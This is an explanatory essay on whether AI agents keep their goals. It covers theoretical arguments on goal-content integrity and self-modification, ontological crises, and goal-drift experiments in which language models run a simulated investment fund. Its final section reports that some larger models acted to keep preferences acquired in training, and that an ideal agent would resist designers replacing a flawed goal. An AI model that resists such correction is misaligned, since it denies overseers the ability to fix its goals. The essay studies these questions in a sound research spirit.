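An agent that ranks outcomes consistently today may rank them differently next month. Many writers on AI safety expect a sufficiently capable agent to prevent such a change, because almost any change to its goals would make the future worse by its current standards. Researchers have mostly tested whether language models keep following a written instruction through a long task, which is a narrower question.

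### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being made to value checkers as well, because the change would lead it to play less chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes a change that reverses an agent's goal, in which an arsonist gives an agent that loves books the goal of burning them.

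The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and repeated the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He limits it to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Subgoals should change whenever the agent learns something relevant. For example, a chess robot whose final goal is to win should drop an opening once it finds a flaw in it.

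Both writers allow exceptions, in which an agent changes its goal because the change serves the goal it already has. An agent might adopt revenge as a goal and let its rivals see this, so that they believe its threats. It might delete part of a goal that takes up a lot of storage and will probably never matter. A poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a company's products. People are often less careful about preserving their goals. Bostrom mentions those who decide to have a child and expect to value the child for its own sake, although they may not yet like children.

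The argument assumes that the agent represents its goal in a form it can reason about, foresees that an event would change the goal, and can prevent the event. Simple systems can do none of this. Omohundro thought that developers might at first leave a system's goals implicit in its code, and that a system able to model its own future would make them explicit. Bostrom adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its reasons to protect its goals. If they are right, an agent's goals become stable only above some minimum level of capability, as a chain reaction sustains itself only above a critical mass.

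A more capable agent also has more ways to change itself, including by accident. Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out which agents would modify themselves in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016).

### Judging the future by today's goal

In one of their examples, an AI plays chess by typing its moves into a program and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its goal with one that gives every situation the top score. Suppose it has 100 games left and would win 60 of them if it kept its current goal, but none if it replaced it, because it would stop trying. The table shows how three kinds of agent would value keeping the goal and replacing it, at one point per win.

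| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | 60 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent scores each future with the goal it will have by then, so it makes the change. The ignorant agent uses its present goal but assumes it will keep playing as well as before. It sees no difference between the choices, so it might make the change by accident. The realistic agent uses its present goal and also predicts how it would play afterwards, so it keeps the goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent that chooses perfectly in this way makes only changes that are harmless as judged by its original goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict improvement.

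The hedonistic agent may be just as intelligent as the realistic one. It can foresee exactly what will happen and still replace its goal, so ability alone does not guarantee stable goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that some common learning methods do not meet the conditions of the proof. A model-free agent learns which actions have led to reward without predicting their consequences, so it never compares possible futures. A Q-learning agent values each action as if it will choose the best actions afterwards, so it overlooks the possibility that a modification will make its later choices worse.

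In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent that has given up a goal is not irrational for failing to pursue it, because the goal is no longer its own. A critic in the online discussion of the paper responds with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic says Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it.

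The critic is right if Marian wants the wall to be blue whatever she wants tomorrow, which would make her a realistic agent. But an agent can have a goal without judging the future that way. A superintelligence might still keep its goals for other reasons, as one of the paper's authors accepts in the same discussion. To predict what an agent will do, we therefore need to know how it evaluates the future, which depends on its design and training.

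### Small mistakes in self-modification

The proof for realistic agents also assumes perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent's choices are slightly worse than perfect. Their agent earns up to one point per step and gives each later step a little less weight, multiplying by a discount factor γ each time. It may make choices that cost it up to ε points, as it values them at the time. After t steps in which it could modify itself, the most it can have lost is

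worst loss = ε / γ^(t − 1)

up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ), which is everything it could still earn.

The loss can grow because discounting makes a distant disaster count for little in advance. With γ at 0.99, all the reward the agent could still earn is worth 100 points today. A change that will ruin the agent 916 steps from now lowers that value by only 100 × 0.99⁹¹⁶, or about 0.01 points. An agent that tolerates mistakes of that size might make the change.

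| Largest mistake the agent tolerates | Steps before it could lose everything |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 458 |
| 0.1 | 687 |
| 0.01 | 916 |
| 0.001 | 1,146 |

Each time the mistakes are cut to a tenth, the horizon grows by only 229 steps, whereas in LeCun's formula for long tasks the same cut makes it ten times as long. Making the agent more patient by raising γ helps much more here. If γ is 0.999 and the agent tolerates mistakes of 0.01 points, it could last about 11,500 steps.

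These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that no human can correct it. They also found that slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong goal are less dangerous. If the agent always chooses perfectly given those beliefs and that goal, being able to modify itself does not increase its worst-case loss. So an agent can want to keep its goal and still gradually lose it through imperfect choices, and becoming more accurate may only delay this.

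### When the model of the world changes

An agent may also have trouble keeping a goal that nobody has tampered with. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose developers define its goal in terms of its model of the world. If the agent later adopts a better model, that model may not contain the things the goal refers to. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not basic, clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all.

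His worked example is much simpler. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. Most people would say it should still go to the right end, but a goal defined as "square 4" would now leave it one square short.

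de Blanc proposes translating the goal by matching the structure of the two models. A computer searches for a map from the new squares to the old ones, and another map back, so that each model can predict as accurately as possible what the other predicts about the agent's moves and what it will see. The best of ten searches matched the ends to the ends and the second and fourth new squares to the second and third old ones. It split the middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares. The first row of the table gives his result, and the second applies the same map to an agent whose old goal was to stand on the third square.

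| Old goal | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third square from the left | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal survives because the agent can still recognise the end of the corridor. The second is ambiguous. The map ranks the square next to the right end highest and gives the middle square half credit, although the third square from the left still exists. An agent that wanted to protect this goal would first have to decide which translation preserved it.

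Developers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent's sensors report, since those reports have the same form under any model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about changes in the world, and an agent with such a goal may manipulate the reports instead. He also suggests that, before switching the agent on, developers could list many possible models and have a program translate the goal into each. That works only for models they have thought of. He calls his own method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also doesn't specify what to do if the agent gets new sensors.

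This resembles the failure of an enlarged design in that the agent's model has grown while its goal has stayed the same, and the two no longer fit. But nothing here corresponds to a load growing faster than strength, so there is no exponent from which to calculate a critical size. The right end of a corridor is as easy to identify among 400 squares as among four. The problem comes from changing to a different kind of model, which need not be larger. A more capable agent may also be better at translating its goal sensibly into the new model, or at asking people what they meant.

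### A fund manager under pressure

A language model's goals can change within a run or through training. During a run, the model's parameters normally stay fixed, and only the text it processes changes. If the model drifts from its instructions, a new run starts with the original ones. Training changes the parameters, so its effects carry over into later runs. The main experiments on goal drift cover only changes within a run.

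Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model received a goal at the start, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned. As it traded shares over a series of quarters, it received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, but never a direct instruction to switch.

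The main drift score compares each run with a run without pressure. If a model puts 80% of its budget into shares that suit its goal without pressure, and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. The highest possible score is 1. Arike and colleagues ran each version 20 times.

When the opening instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, the more capable models drifted further. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, while the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When the instructions added that profit was the "one and only goal" and that the model should ignore emissions, drift fell sharply in all four. Some of the measured drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of vague instructions. A fund manager who hears from many worried stakeholders might also conclude that the firm's priorities have changed. The emails caused the most drift when they appealed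 to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value.

A harder test used the emphatic instructions and gave each model two goals in turn. The model had to pursue profit until the fund reached a target, then return to its main goal of cutting emissions and sell the high-emission shares it had bought. Models tended to drift more after pursuing profit for longer. GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tested, and substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, even under pressure by email to pursue profit. Its purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, though in the hardest versions it kept a few shares it should have sold.

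Most of the drift in this test came from failing to sell old shares. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought almost the right shares after the switch but increasingly held on to the old ones. Checking only purchases would not have revealed this.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether the models drifted because the original instructions lose influence as they get further away in the text. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and the models mostly drifted much less than before. When they instead kept the incoming messages and replaced the model's own replies with meaningless sentences, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that models drift because they imitate the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. Such imitation would also explain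 why returning to the emissions goal was so hard, since the model had to do the opposite of everything in its recent record.

### Drift from another model's history

Newer models resist the original pressure much better, but a record of bad decisions can still make them drift from their goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulation to test six models, two of them both with and without reasoning. In the basic test, the models had to pursue profit while under pressure to cut emissions for 30 steps. Only GPT-4o mini drifted, apart from minor fluctuations in the other models.

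The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each model continue it for ten more steps. They repeated each test ten times. They also had models take over runs after a switch of goals, and ran a test in which they reversed the goal in the opening instructions halfway through a model's own run.

| Test | Models that consistently followed the assigned goal |
|---|---|
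| Pressure for 30 steps | All except GPT-4o mini |
| Takeover after 30 steps of pressure and drift | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini |
| Takeover after a goal switch at step 16 | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| Takeover after a goal switch at step 32 | GPT-5.1 |
| Instructions reversed after 15 steps | The GPT and Gemini models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning |

In the first takeover test, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally continued in GPT-4o mini's direction and drifted further. Models that reasoned before answering did better, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the right goal in their reasoning and then pursued it badly. This resembles the results with running totals, where wrong answers in a model's record led to more wrong answers and reasoning helped.

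Some of these failures are milder than the word "drift" suggests. After the switch at step 32, most models spent new money on profitable shares but did not sell the environmental shares that GPT-4o mini had left them. Menon and colleagues score the whole fund, from 0 if all the money suits the goal to 1 if none does, so a model that makes every new purchase correctly but leaves 70% of the fund in the wrong shares scores 0.7. They count this as drift because they explicitly instructed the model to use its whole budget.

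In the reversal test, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit after their instructions changed the goal from profit to emissions. Omohundro predicts that a capable agent will hold on to its old goal, but these models were more likely imitating the earlier record than deciding to protect the goal.

Menon and colleagues also asked whether models resist drift because they prioritize the developer's opening instructions over a user's later messages. When a user told the models to cut emissions instead, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini kept pursuing profit in every run. Qwen3-235B followed the opening instructions next most often, although it drifted easily in other tests, and the Gemini models usually obeyed the user. How well a model kept to its opening instructions in a direct conflict therefore didn't reliably predict whether it would drift.

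In a second simulation, the models ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. They were instructed to put insured patients first but pressured to put the sickest first. After taking over from a drifting GPT-4o mini under pressure, every model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered. The task has fewer possible actions than running a fund, which may make the right one easier to find. The researchers ran each of these tests only five times.

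The takeover results are more useful as a warning than as a measurement. All the takeovers in the first trading test started from one GPT-4o mini run, so they do not show how much the results depend on that run's history. They also do not isolate the effect of scale, because the models differ in training, age and use of reasoning as well as size. Qwen3-235B was among the easiest to mislead despite its 235 billion parameters.

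### Longer runs and lasting changes

A run of 100,000 tokens is short compared with the work that agents now do. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of useless behaviour and rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear link to how much of the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) was full. An agent caught in such a loop has stopped pursuing its goal, although this is more a failure of coherence than a change of goal.

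Agents also lose instructions because, on a long task, the software around a model often replaces older parts of its record with a summary to save space. *The Horizon Gap* warns that a summary can silently leave out rules the agent was supposed to follow. An agent that no longer has a rule in its record can break it without any pressure or imitation.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift is hard to catch as it happens because it builds up through actions that each look plausible, and that a check at the end may find it only after the agent has wasted a lot of work. The paper proposes training a second agent to watch the first and correct it along the way. Because drift is gradual, the experiments are also limited in how well they can test Omohundro's argument. He imagined an agent that sees a change coming and weighs it up, whereas a drifting fund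 manager may never face a choice between two goals.

The argument applies more directly to training, where developers deliberately change what a model values. Some larger models have acted to keep preferences they acquired in training, while smaller ones did not. If this tendency strengthens with scale, developers will find it harder to fix a mistake in a capable model's goals. Everitt and colleagues note that their realistic agent would resist designers who tried to replace a badly specified goal. Menon and colleagues raise a similar concern about models that do not drift.
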